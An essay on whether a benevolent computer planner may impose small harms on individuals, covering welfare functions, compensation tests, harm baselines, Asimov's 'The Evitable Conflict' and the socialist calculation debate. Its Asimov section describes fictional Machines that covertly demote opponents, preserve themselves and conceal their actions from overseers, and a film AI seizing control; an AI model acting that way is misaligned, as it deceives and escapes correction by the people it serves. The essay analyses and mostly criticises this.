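# Benevolent Planning by Computer and the Ethics of Small Harms to Individuals

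## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

Economic planning is the allocation of work, goods and services by a central decision-maker rather than by many separate buyers and sellers. This decision-maker, the planner, can be a ministry, a committee or a computer. Welfare economics, which ranks outcomes by how well people fare in them, has long used an imaginary planner as a theoretical device. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe this "social planner" as a real or fictitious entity that represents a society's preferences and decides how much weight each person's interests get.

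Suppose a computer planner decides who works the night shift, which district gets new buses first and whose street the lorries use. It is benevolent, meaning it aims for the good of the people it governs and has no interest opposed to theirs. Yet its best plan leaves a few people slightly worse off so that the group as a whole does better. The question is when, if ever, the planner is justified in imposing these losses. Isaac Asimov imagined such machines in a 1950 story, and moral philosophers still disagree about whether other people's gains can ever outweigh one person's loss.

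Other planners also cause losses, but for reasons that raise different problems. A hostile planner aims to harm people, and a corrupt one serves its owners or its friends. A planner with a mistaken goal might exhaust its drivers to maximise the number of recorded deliveries. In all these cases, repairing the goal or removing the planner ends the losses. Under a benevolent planner with the right goal, losses come from scarcity instead, because somebody has to work the night shift. Even well-meant reforms in a market economy cause losses. The British economist John Hicks observed in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939) that any ordinary change of policy shifts prices, and that any shift in prices helps one side of a market and damages the other.

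### One plan for a hundred people

Suppose a hundred people each have 20 hours of free time a week. The computer finds a new delivery rota that will give 99 of them one extra hour, once. The hundredth, a driver, will lose ten hours that same week. The gains come to 99 hours and the loss to 10, so the sum is +89 hours.

A utilitarian judges the plan by that sum. Classic utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it, holds that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater total of good minus bad than any other act available. The size of each gain and loss counts, not just the number of people who benefit, so the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misstates the view. If the driver lost 100 hours instead of ten, the plan would still benefit 99 people out of a hundred, but the sum would be −1 and a utilitarian would reject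 it. The sum is also impartial because, according to the introductory text *Types of Utilitarianism*, a given quantity of well-being is equally valuable no matter whose it is.

Using hours as a stand-in for well-being assumes that an hour is worth the same to everyone, which is false of a parent with a newborn and a retired neighbour. Hicks compared the problem to taking one temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Adding up their readings requires weighting them, and equal weights are only one of many choices. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, still defends comparing well-being between people, partly with the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increment of happiness a person can perceive might serve as a common unit. For now, we will assume that an hour is worth the same to all hundred people.

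A utilitarian sum is an example of a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's well-being into a single score for the planner to maximise. Its general form is W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is a possible state of society and Uᵢ(x) is how well person i fares in it. Which state scores highest depends on the shape of W. Rosenfeld and Xu list several common shapes, and the delivery rota scores as follows under four of them.

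| Formula | Before the plan | With the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone's hours | 20 | 20.89 | accept |
| Average minus λ times the variance (λ is the planner's dislike of inequality) | 20 | 20.89 − 1.20λ | accept if λ is below about 0.74 |
| Geometric mean (multiply all hundred figures, take the hundredth root) | 20 | 20.84 | accept |
| Hours of the worst-off person | 20 | 10 | reject |

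So the same facts yield opposite verdicts, and the verdict in the second row depends on a number that somebody has to choose. A designer who picks the plain average is also making that choice. As Rosenfeld and Xu argue, using uniform weights means taking a position on how benefits should be distributed.

The last row is maximin, the rule that judges a plan by its worst-off person. Economists took it from the philosopher John Rawls, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that they were slow to see that Rawls applied his principle to "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, and not to utility. Maximin depends only on how badly off the worst-off person is, regardless of who loses what, so it doesn't ban losses, although it is easy to misread that way. Suppose the driver starts with 40 free hours and everyone else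 has 20. A plan that reduces the driver's hours to 30 and raises the other 99 people's to 21 passes because the worst-off position rises from 20 to 21, even though the driver loses the same ten hours.

### Winners, losers and compensation

The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, does forbid losses. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The rota is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves the driver worse off. Hardly any public policies are Pareto improvements, so economists looked for a less strict rule.

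In 1939 Hicks and a fellow economist, Nicholas Kaldor, proposed what became the Kaldor–Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. The rota passes easily. Ten hours divided among 99 winners is about six minutes each, so every winner could compensate the driver, say by taking over some of the driver's chores, and keep nearly 54 minutes. Kaldor's own example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain, which hurt landowners and helped people who ate bread. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, records that he considered whether to compensate the landowners a political question, on which an economist, as an economist, could hardly give an opinion.

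The test's weak point is that it does not require the winners to pay the losers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on economic justice presents this as a dilemma. If the winners do pay, everyone gains and the Pareto principle is enough by itself. If they do not, the driver is still ten hours worse off, and it helps little that 99 people could have made up the loss. The entry adds that the test tends to favour the rich when money is the measure, since they can offer large sums for whatever they want. A planner that counted willingness to pay would routinely send the lorries down poor streets.

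The test also has a logical defect, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 and which can appear when a change increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another. Suppose plan X gives Adam two loaves and Eve one pint of milk, while plan Y gives Adam one loaf and Eve two pints. Each of them would rather have one loaf and one pint than two of their usual item. Moving from X to Y passes the test because Eve could then give Adam a pint, which would leave her as well off as under X and him better off, with a loaf and a pint instead of two loaves. But moving back from Y to X also passes, because Adam could then give Eve a loaf. A computer that applied the test mechanically could therefore order the change and then order its reversal. This can happen in a real economy, which has many goods. The rota avoids it only because it deals in a single good, free time, and The New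 Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law confirms that adding up gains and losses is consistent when there is only one good.

Hicks cared more about the losers than the test that bears his name requires. He did not think that the winners always owe compensation, but he complained that reformers had so often withheld it that progress had produced "a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a scheme for paying the losers, and to count what the scheme itself costs. Counting those costs matters a good deal when the harms are small. If collecting six minutes from each of 99 people takes an hour of everyone's time in forms and appeals, repaying the driver wipes out the whole gain.

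### Before and after the draw

Suppose now that the computer picks the driver by lot from all hundred people. Before the draw, each person has a 99 per cent chance of gaining an hour and a 1 per cent chance of losing ten, for an average gain of 0.89 hours, or about 53 minutes. If people care only about the average, the plan is now a Pareto improvement ex ante, meaning that everybody gains when the plan is judged by people's prospects before anyone knows who will lose. One person still loses ten hours ex post, when the plan is judged by its results.

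It is not obvious which of the two should count. The economist Peter Diamond argued for prospects in 1967. A planner that maximises expected welfare and is indifferent between giving one indivisible benefit to Adam and giving it to Eve must also be indifferent between either of those and tossing a coin. Yet the coin toss looks fairer, because it gives each of them a chance. The philosopher John Broome then described an even better lottery, in which both get the benefit on heads and neither does on tails. Their chances are the same as under Diamond's coin, and they end up equal whatever happens. No one has found it easy to write a formula that ranks all these options in the order that seems right, and the Stanford entry describes welfare under uncertainty as a matter that still baffles the field.

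Hicks drew the same distinction for a more practical reason. A planner can only equate the costs and benefits it expects, so a plan that is optimal according to its forecasts may not be optimal in fact. For example, the driver's hours may be forecast at ten and turn out to be fifteen.

### When is a harm minor?

A minor harm is a loss, measured from a stated baseline, that is small and recoverable for the person who bears it. The baseline is the situation against which that person's outcome is compared, and choosing it causes most of the difficulty.

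Whether the plan harms the driver, and by how much, depends on the baseline. The driver ends the week with 10 free hours, which is ten fewer than before the plan. But if the economy without a planner would be so badly coordinated that everyone had only 8 free hours, the driver has gained two. A third possible baseline is a fair share of what the plan produces. The hundred people end up with 2,089 free hours in total, so an equal share is 20.89, and the driver is nearly eleven hours short of it.

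Philosophers of harm have argued over versions of this choice for years. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) sets out the standard counterfactual account, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened. This account doesn't settle which of a planner's actions should count as the event. The driver would have had 20 hours without this week's rota, but 8 if the computer had never been installed. The account also implies that a planner that controls everything can harm people very easily, since anyone it doesn't give a second bicycle is worse off than if it had given them one.

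Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that comparing how a person fares now with how they fared before is more plausible than its critics allow. *What it means for an event to harm* combines a similar historical baseline with the requirement that the event cause the loss. But a historical baseline is awkward in some cases. If a flood was about to leave the driver with 5 hours and the plan secured 10, the driver still has fewer than last week, yet it seems perverse to complain about the computer. On another view, being badly off is itself the harm, and no comparison is needed.

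The philosopher Alastair Norcross gives up on finding the one correct baseline. In his view, an act can leave a person worse off only relative to some named alternative, and it may leave the same person better off relative to another. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary notion of harm against him. Even if Eggleston is right, planners would do well to name the alternative, because a computer that may choose its comparison afterwards can make almost any loss look like a gain. "Life without any planner" is the easiest baseline to misuse in this way, because after some decades of planning nobody can observe it, and the planner will probably be the one estimating it.

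Circumstances matter as well as baselines. Losing ten of 20 free hours makes for a bad week, but someone who has only ten loses all their free time, and if they needed those hours to visit a dying parent, no later gift of hours replaces them. Economic models tend to rule out such cases. DeMartino, in *Harming Irreparably*, traces this to the assumption that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another, which implies that every harm is reparable. He also thinks that economists err in the opposite direction, since Hicks counted even a trivial disappointment at the shops as a loss. A planner therefore needs some way other than counting hours to distinguish trivial losses from irreparable ones.

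If the rota runs a hundred times and each person drives once, everyone gains 99 hours, loses ten and finishes 89 ahead. A fresh lottery each time does nearly as well. A person would have to be drawn ten times in a hundred to finish behind, and the odds of that are below one in ten million. This shows the appeal of what DeMartino regards as the best defence of the Kaldor–Hicks test, which is that over a long run of such changes everybody comes out ahead even though somebody loses each time. But the defence relies on the losses falling on different people. An efficient planner has a reason to keep choosing the same driver, who perhaps lives nearest the depot and has no children to collect. After a hundred rounds that driver has lost 1,000 hours, although the computer recorded each loss as minor. And if one of the losses was irreparable, taking turns does not make up for it.

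### What the evidence has to settle

Whether a benevolent computer may run the rota depends on three questions. The first is whether it can know how much each person loses. It needs to know what ten hours are worth to this driver, but people hold such information privately and sometimes have good reason to exaggerate it. The second is whether a computer that knows the loss may impose it, and whether the answer changes if the driver is compensated, had a fair chance of escaping the loss, or has lost before. The third is whether it matters that the computer feels nothing for the driver. A human official who took the ten hours might regret it. That regret might be part of treating the driver decently, or a safeguard against taking too much, or it might make no difference to anyone but the official.

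## Asimov's Machines and the rule of minimal harm

Isaac Asimov described a benevolent computer planner in detail in "The Evitable Conflict", a short story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950. Asimov (1950) then made it the last story in *I, Robot*, a collection of linked stories about robots. The story is set in 2052, when four computers, the Machines, run the world economy, one for each of the world's four Regions. They have ended famine, unemployment and war, and people follow their instructions because the instructions work. Like Asimov's other robots, the Machines obey the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders and the Third to protect itself, each only as far as the earlier laws allow.

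Stephen Byerley, the Co-ordinator of the world government, has noticed faults that ought not to occur. He visits the officials in charge of the Regions to ask about these faults, and by the end of his tour he also knows who has lost by each one. Several of the losers belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful industrialists and managers who oppose the Machines.

| Place | What went wrong | Who lost |
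|---|---|---|
| World Steel | It produced 20,000 long tons too much | The directors, five of them members of the Society, are losing their hold on the industry |
| Mexican Canal | A cave-in put it two months behind schedule | The engineer Francisco Villafranca, a member, refused a lower post and quit |
| Almaden mercury mines | Output has fallen short since the spring | Consolidated Cinnabar, which had at least one member among its men, is selling the mines |
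| An iodine plant in the East | The Machine let a more efficient rival open in the same city, without a warning | Rama Vrasayana, a member, lost the plant and works for the rival on lower pay |
| Tientsin hydroponics works | Several vats closed | A few thousand workers lost their jobs for a time |

None of this is serious. The surplus steel would cover a few days of world demand at most, and waste in the Eastern Region is still below a tenth of one per cent of turnover. But in the Machines' first years it was closer to a thousandth of one per cent, so it has risen by as much as a hundredfold. Ching Hso-lin, who runs the Region, attributes the rise to its yeast industry, which has grown to twenty times its former size.

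### Calvin's inference

Byerley works by elimination. Vincent Silver, the research director at the company that makes robots, assures him that the Machines cannot err, but admits that no human can check this, because each Machine came from ten rounds of design in which one artificial brain did the calculations for the next. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, rules out false data. He says a Machine would reject an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa because the figure conflicts with the rest of its data. Byerley concludes that the Machines give correct answers and that members of the Society ignore those answers to discredit the Machines and regain power.

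Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, thinks he has the explanation backwards. She points out that every act of disobedience becomes data for the Machine's next problem. If a steelworks always produces 10 per cent less than it is told to, and the Machine needs 900 tons, it will order 1,000. In general, the Machine adjusts its instructions to offset the deviation it expects. Predictable disobedience therefore has no effect on the result and cannot explain a surplus of steel. If the Machine does not make mistakes, it must have intended the surplus.

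Calvin thinks that because the Machines work for everyone at once, the First Law now means to them that no Machine may harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. She reasons that economic disruption harms humanity most, and that the destruction of the Machines is the most likely cause of such disruption. Their first duty is therefore to preserve themselves for humanity's sake, although self-protection came last in the original Three Laws. The Society threatens the Machines, so they cause just enough trouble to remove its members from positions of influence.

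The repeated failures of Society members don't show whether Calvin is right, because Byerley also expects people who ignore good advice to do badly. Villafranca's case fits Calvin's theory better than Byerley's. He insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. Lincoln Ngoma, the head of the Tropic Region, assumed that Villafranca was making excuses, but if Calvin is right, he was telling the truth. Calvin also predicts that any attempt to outlaw the Society will run into trouble at every turn, but the story ends before Byerley can try.

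The theory has two weaknesses. It rests on Silver's assurance that the Machines cannot err, and once Calvin accepts this, any blunder looks like part of a plan. A Machine that had miscalculated the demand for steel would leave the same evidence. The theory also leaves out the workers at Tientsin, who are by far the largest group of losers. Nothing connects them with the Society, and Calvin never mentions them again. They may be casualties of ordinary inefficiency, or bystanders whom the Machines thought it acceptable to hurt. Calvin calls her conclusion a guess, though one based on a lifetime's experience.

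### What "minimally" means

Calvin believes there are limits on what the Machines may do to their opponents. She points out that Vrasayana is not badly hurt and can still earn a living, because a Machine "cannot harm a human being more than minimally", and can do even that only to save a greater number.

"Minimally" could set a ceiling, so that nobody may lose more than some small amount, whatever is at stake, or it could mean the least harm that will do the job, which might be a great deal. Suppose Villafranca had kept his post despite every scandal. A ceiling would have required the Machine to leave him there, but under the second reading it could have harmed him more severely. Calvin's remark about Vrasayana's livelihood suggests that she has a ceiling in mind, and Vrasayana needs one if the rule is to protect him reliably.

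The source of the ceiling is unclear. The original First Law forbids all harm to individuals, while the version for humanity does not mention individuals and so sets no limit on harm to any one of them. Perhaps both versions remain in force. A Machine must then either harm Vrasayana or let harm come to others, so it breaks the original law either way and can only choose the smaller breach. That would explain why the Machines do no more damage than they need to, but not why there is a ceiling, since the smaller of two breaches can still be large.

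The Machines decide what harm is minimal. The only humans who judge that harm, Calvin and Ching, have lost nothing. Ching says that Vrasayana has less pay and responsibility now but isn't suffering, which seems to compare him with someone destitute. Compared with his own earlier position, Vrasayana has lost his plant, some of his income and much of his standing. Byerley interviews none of the people who lost out, so the reader never learns what Vrasayana would say.

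Villafranca's loss is harder to call minimal. On Calvin's account, the Machine must have given Villafranca figures that ignored the effect of heavy rain on the canal's banks, then produced different figures when officials reran his data after the cutting caved in. Nobody died, as far as Ngoma remembers. But cave-ins can kill, and unless the Machine could predict where every labourer would be standing, it risked their lives to remove one engineer. That risk may not have been small, even though the resulting harm was. Villafranca also carries the blame for an error he did not make, and another job would not clear his name.

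Limiting each harm also doesn't limit the total. Near the end of the story, Calvin speculates that people might be happier in a farming civilisation with a smaller population, or in a society divided into rigid castes. If so, she says, the Machines must take humanity there, preferably without telling anyone. Moving someone to the bottom of a caste system is more than a minimal harm, so the Machines could keep to their rule only by doing it in thousands of small steps, just as a driver who gets every shift on the delivery rota loses 1,000 hours ten at a time.

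### Saving people from the Machines' opponents

The requirement to save a greater number hardly restrains the Machines. The Society has not attacked them, and they are acting only on the chance that its members will persuade the public to abandon them and that war will follow. Asimov's Earth has 3.3 billion inhabitants, so a one in a hundred million chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone amounts to 33 expected deaths, more than the handful of people whom Calvin lists as losers. A planner responsible for the whole world can justify almost any precaution in this way, so nearly all the restraint has to come from the limit on what each person may lose.

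Because the Machines single out opponents, two of the usual remedies, a lottery and full compensation, are also unavailable. A lottery could pick the driver for the delivery rota, since anyone would do, but it would be useless against the Society, because the plan succeeds only if the people who lose their posts are the ones who threaten the Machines. The Machine could have made up Vrasayana's lost pay, but restoring his influence would have defeated the plan's purpose.

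The Society's members object to the Machines because they think the Machines destroy human initiative. When Calvin explains her theory, Byerley replies that this means the Society is right and humanity has lost its say in its own future, and she does not dispute it. By her account, the Machines demote people for resisting a loss of control that has really happened. A planner can do this without malice or vanity if it concludes that its own survival is good for everybody, as the Machines correctly do in the story.

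One argument for the Machines is that Byerley's own plan was worse. He meant to ban the Society, dismiss its members from every responsible post and make applicants for such posts swear they did not belong to it, and he accepted that this would take away some basic civil liberties. The Machines leave the Society legal and hurt only a few of its members. Those members also run whole industries, so they have far more power to disrupt the economy than most dissidents. But Byerley expected to take his plan to a Congress, and the members would at least have known who was punishing them.

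### "The matter admits of no explanation"

Before he consulted Calvin, Byerley gave a Machine the original data on steel, its own answer and the overproduction that followed, and asked it to account for the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver suspected that the First Law prevented it from discussing data which implied that it could harm someone. Calvin notices that the Machine did not deny having an explanation. She argues that it would not admit one because people would be unhappy, and hurt in their pride, if they knew how much of their future the Machines were directing.

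Whatever the ethics of such a deception, it prevents the people harmed from holding the Machines to the rule of minimal harm. Vrasayana believes that he lost to a competitor, so he cannot object that the Machine took too much from him or ask it for compensation. The secrecy also nearly caused another injustice when Byerley set out to punish the Society for faults that the Machines had engineered. If the Machines may hide any harm that people would be upset to discover, they will have the most reason to hide the harms that people would most want to stop.

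Byerley responds, "How horrible!" Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She tells him that humanity never had any real say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war, and economic and social forces it did not understand. Now the Machines understand those forces and can end the conflicts that people used to think inevitable.

Calvin's reply is right about how little control people had, but it treats two kinds of powerlessness as one. Unlike a drought, the Machines single people out for their opinions and adjust when they resist. People can also learn to predict droughts and build reservoirs, but Calvin says no one can stop the Machines. Even limited control is better than none, because Byerley's office and the Congress could at least change course after a bad decision. The history Byerley recites at the start of the story does support Calvin, because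 in it people with more say over their affairs fought one war after another. If the choice really is between those wars and Vrasayana's demotion, Calvin's "perhaps" is reasonable.

Readers disagree about the ending, much as the characters do. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, an online critical note, interprets it as expressing anxiety about losing human control, with robots sacrificing individuals for the good of humanity. A March 2026 Deseret News article comparing the story with present-day AI suggests that Asimov deliberately left the judgment to his readers.

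### The Zeroth Law and the film

Asimov returned to Calvin's version of the First Law in his later novels. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robot Daneel calls it the Zeroth Law because it takes precedence over the other three. Under this law, a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The law does not require that harm to individuals be minimal. Daneel's companion Giskard is the first robot to act on it, and the strain destroys him because he cannot be certain that his action will benefit humanity.

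In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel concedes that the Zeroth Law never worked in practice. He explains that a robot can estimate an injury to a person, who is a concrete object, but humanity is an abstraction. This problem also affects the Machines. Calvin replaces "a human being" with "humanity" as though a Machine could measure harm to both in the same way. The Machines measure harm by economic disruption, which is only a stand-in for how well people's lives are going.

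*Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012) recounts Daneel's drastic eventual solution, which is to join humanity into a single telepathic organism. He works in secret and hides for millennia the fact that he is a robot, since people would not accept guidance from an artefact. The organism's common good will be concrete, so a robot can pursue it, and its members will value the whole above themselves. The objection from the separateness of persons, that one person's gain does not make up for another person's loss, will no longer apply because there will be no separate persons.

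In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, the central computer, VIKI, reasons like the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" but without their restraint. It concludes that the First Law requires it to protect humanity as a whole, chiefly from itself. VIKI accepts that some people will have to die, and it sends household robots to confine the population indoors by force. Sonny, a robot with feelings, understands the argument but rejects it as too heartless. The Machines and VIKI start from almost the same premise, so the difference between Vrasayana's pay cut and a violent coup depends on Calvin's one clause about minimal harm, the part of her theory that the Laws support least.

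### What can a story establish?

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1970), in *Fantastyka i futurologia*, searched science fiction for predictions of what might really happen, after reading some 62,000 pages of it in books alone. *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa*, a Polish article on literary visions of artificial intelligence, notes that his study portrayed American science fiction very unfavourably. Yet Lem praised the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable both for forecasting and as an idea about the real world.

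The praise is deserved if it means that Asimov found a real possibility. His Machines are benevolent, obey a limit on the harm they do and still answer to nobody, and these traits are consistent with one another, even if the source of the limit is unclear. The story also shows harms that a sum of gains and losses would miss, such as the ruined reputation of an honest engineer. But neither this story nor a hundred like it would make such planners more likely, because Asimov chose to make his Machines benevolent and accurate, and another author could just as easily have chosen otherwise.

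*Artificial Instinct* (2021), a paper on Lem's robots, criticizes some scholars for overlooking this limit and quoting Asimov's laws in serious work on AI ethics as if they were genuine proposals. Googe (2017), in *I Ought to be Thy Adam*, reads the laws more sympathetically, arguing that Asimov was offering a practical ethics based on behaviour, for humans as well as robots. But "The Evitable Conflict" makes the laws look like a poor design. The Machines reinterpret them without being told to, putting humanity in the place of the individual, and their makers find out only because Calvin guesses.

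### The cotton buyers

Mackenzie is sure that nobody can deceive a Machine, but he warns Byerley not to think that it knows everything. His example is the cotton trade. An experienced buyer pulls a tuft from a bale, feels it, teases it apart, perhaps listens to it crackle and touches it with his tongue, and then assigns the cotton to one of about a dozen classes. Prices and blends depend on his decision. He weighs several dozen properties without being aware of it. No textile chemist knows exactly what these properties are, and the buyer can't explain his judgement, so there is nothing to feed into the Machine. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related objection to central planning five years earlier.

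The example suggests that the Machines' data may be correct but incomplete, a simpler explanation for the faults that Byerley's process of elimination omits. Ngoma remembers that work in Mexico once fell behind because there were too few women in the neighbourhood, and no one had thought to give the Machine any data about sex. Silver did consider a lack of data in the case of the steel but thought it unlikely. Mackenzie thinks that the dislocations might not occur if more people knew which questions to put to the Machines. If he is right, Vrasayana lost his plant through an oversight, and Calvin is wrong to think that the Machines caused the loss deliberately.

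Missing knowledge also makes the rule of minimal harm hard to apply, even if Calvin is right about everything else. In the Deseret News article, the bioethicist Wendell Wallach says that applying principles takes a great deal of social knowledge. A robot that must not injure people would have to tell whether a figure holding a knife over a fallen soldier is an enemy or a medic. A Machine that must harm people no more than minimally has to judge how much a loss will hurt a particular person. It can look up Vrasayana's old and new salaries. What the plant meant to him is more like the feel of a tuft of cotton, and he might not be able to put it into figures even if asked.

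## Economic theory: what a planning computer can know about people's losses

Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could know enough to run an economy. This dispute, the socialist calculation debate, was about states that owned the factories, mines and railways, not about small losses to individuals, such as a driver losing ten free hours. But it bears on those losses too, because a planner that doesn't know what things cost, or what people would give up to have them, can't tell whether a loss is small or whether it could have avoided the loss.

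### The price of sparing someone

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate by assuming that the planners were benevolent. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) points out that he even assumed they had a finished list of the goods that people needed. He thought they would fail anyway, because they could not work out how to make those goods without waste.

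If the state owns every machine and all the raw materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price. A planner then has no way to compare methods that use different materials. Martinez, in *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), gives the example of a builder choosing between wood, ceramic and marble for a floor. In a market, ceramic becomes more expensive when other people need it urgently, and the builder switches to wood. A planner has only tonnes of clay and cubic metres of timber, with no common unit for comparing them.

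The same gap affects the delivery rota. Suppose a second van would save the driver's ten hours. Whether to use it depends on what else the van could be doing. A planner that overvalues vans will take the driver's time even when the van has little other use, and will record the loss as unavoidable. Some early socialists, among them August Bebel and Karl Kautsky, wanted to value everything in hours of labour. Mises replied that this ignores the scarcity of everything else, such as natural resources. Scoring the rota in hours of free time has the same defect, since it treats vans and diesel as if they cost nothing.

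In the 1930s the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. Bianet's *Komünizmin makineleri*, a Turkish history of computers and planning, describes Lange's scheme, in which the board announces a price for each machine or material, then lowers it when stocks pile up and raises it when there is a shortage. If vans stand idle at 100 a day, the board tries 90 without needing to know why nobody wanted them.

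Lange kept ordinary markets for consumer goods and labour, and for small losses this matters more than his method of setting prices. In his economy, a manager learns how much people mind a night shift by offering a wage and seeing who accepts it. A planner who simply assigns the shift gets no such evidence, and could set excellent prices for vans without knowing what wage a driver would accept for giving up his evenings.

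Trial and error also hurts people. Friedrich Hayek, Mises's ally, objected in 1940 that the board could correct a price only after seeing its effects, and that until then some people would go without goods. Lange later made a similar complaint about markets, saying that each wrong guess leads to a bankruptcy or a wave of unemployment. Figures in Gmeiner and Harper's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* support him, though both men oppose planning. They put the failure rate of new consumer products at around 40 per cent, and only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. The number of people a planner hurts by mistake should therefore be compared with the number markets hurt by mistake, which is far from zero.

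### Hayek's argument from scattered knowledge

Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" disputes an assumption behind Lange's scheme that somebody could have all the relevant facts in one place. Much of what matters is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which lorry is about to leave half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. Often it is also tacit, meaning that the people who have it, like Asimov's cotton buyers, can't put it into words.

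Hayek thought prices avoid the problem. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing about the essay for Project Syndicate in 2023, quotes its best-known example. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users cut back, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

A market can ration a scarce metal without anyone knowing how much each user loses by cutting back. When the price rises, users who can easily switch to another metal do so and the others pay more, so the cuts fall mostly on people who lose little by them, though unequal incomes distort this sorting. A planner that orders the cuts has to estimate each user's loss first.

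Whether a computer could close this gap depends on how one reads Hayek. If the knowledge exists but is hard to transmit, then sensors, sales records and software should help. But many of his followers hold that some of it doesn't exist until people make choices. Boboc writes in *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?* that people's preferences come to light through market dealings and aren't available to collect beforehand. The Dutch pension investor APG gives the example of the iPhone in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), noting that consumers weren't asking for one in 2006.

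People may also not know what a loss means to them until they live through it. A driver whom the planner asks on Monday to value ten free hours may have no idea, and may discover on Friday that those hours included a daughter's last match of the season. But this reading proves less about losses than about inventions, because people can learn what a loss means to them under a planner as well as in a market, and the planner can ask them afterwards. The answer comes too late to help that driver, but it may help the planner treat later drivers better.

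### From Cybersyn to AI

Chile made the best-known attempt to plan by computer. In the early 1970s its socialist government brought in Stafford Beer, a British specialist in control systems, to help design Cybersyn, a network through which factories would send production data to an operations room in Santiago. Cybersyn is weak evidence about whether a computer can plan an economy, because the government was also fixing the prices of thousands of goods and the military coup of 1973 ended the project. Martinez, who writes for a free-market advocacy group, nevertheless counts it as a failure because shortages multiplied. Because Cybersyn was a system for production data, it might have shown that a factory had missed its target, but not what the workers lost by working overtime to catch up.

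Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, give the most careful argument that AI weakens Hayek's case. They model a headquarters and several local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. A manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood is useful only together with the café. If that knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the manager should own the café, because ownership gives her a stronger reason to learn what the neighbours like. If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can take over both. For a chain of similar cafés, central control is then certain to produce more when

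λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number headquarters can track at once. λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could produce alone. With a hundred cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than 2.41 to satisfy the condition if headquarters can track 50 cafés. If it can track all hundred, a factor of 1.21 is enough. Better computers raise K, and so favour the centre even if coordination is no more valuable than before.

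Decades ago, some firms began to centralise the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought only the person on the spot could use. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

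But they did it inside a market economy, where they bought flour and shelving at market prices and an employee who hated the new hours could leave. They mainly centralised knowledge of what customers buy. The model also leaves out employees' losses. It counts output and the effort of managers and headquarters, but not the loss to an assistant who has to come in on her day off. An economist could add that loss, but would have to find out how large it is.

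Other economists disagree about how much any of this changes. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that computing power can't replace the process of discovery that competition sets off. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed planning to be impossible in principle. Dapprich and Greenwood use Mises's distinction between deciding what to produce and deciding how to produce it. They argue that computers have a good chance of helping with the second, for which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was already developing techniques. Finding out what people want is a separate problem, and many advocates of planning, including Lange, would leave much of it to something like a consumer market. Finding out how much the driver minds losing ten hours is part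 of this problem, where the case for computers is weaker.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu brought the argument to a wider public. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reproduces an extract in which he suggests that AI could serve a socialist planned economy that "was never remotely realistic — until now". Boboc's reply cites Lucas Engelhardt's estimate that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion people means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take a leading supercomputer 10.5 quintillion years. That is the time needed to find a perfect plan, which no market finds either. A planner only has to do better than the alternative, and a rota for a hundred people is a far smaller problem.

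The objection based on the nature of knowledge is harder to answer, and some people who build AI share it. Thinking Machines, an AI company that DBx (2026) quotes on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and private, and that greater intelligence does not solve this problem.

Acemoglu calls AI socialism only a superficial challenge to Hayek, partly because it would concentrate power. He points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people starved. By definition, a benevolent planner would not do this, but the example shows that good information about people's losses doesn't by itself protect them. A planner that knows how much loss each driver can bear could use that knowledge to spare the drivers or to take that much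 from each.

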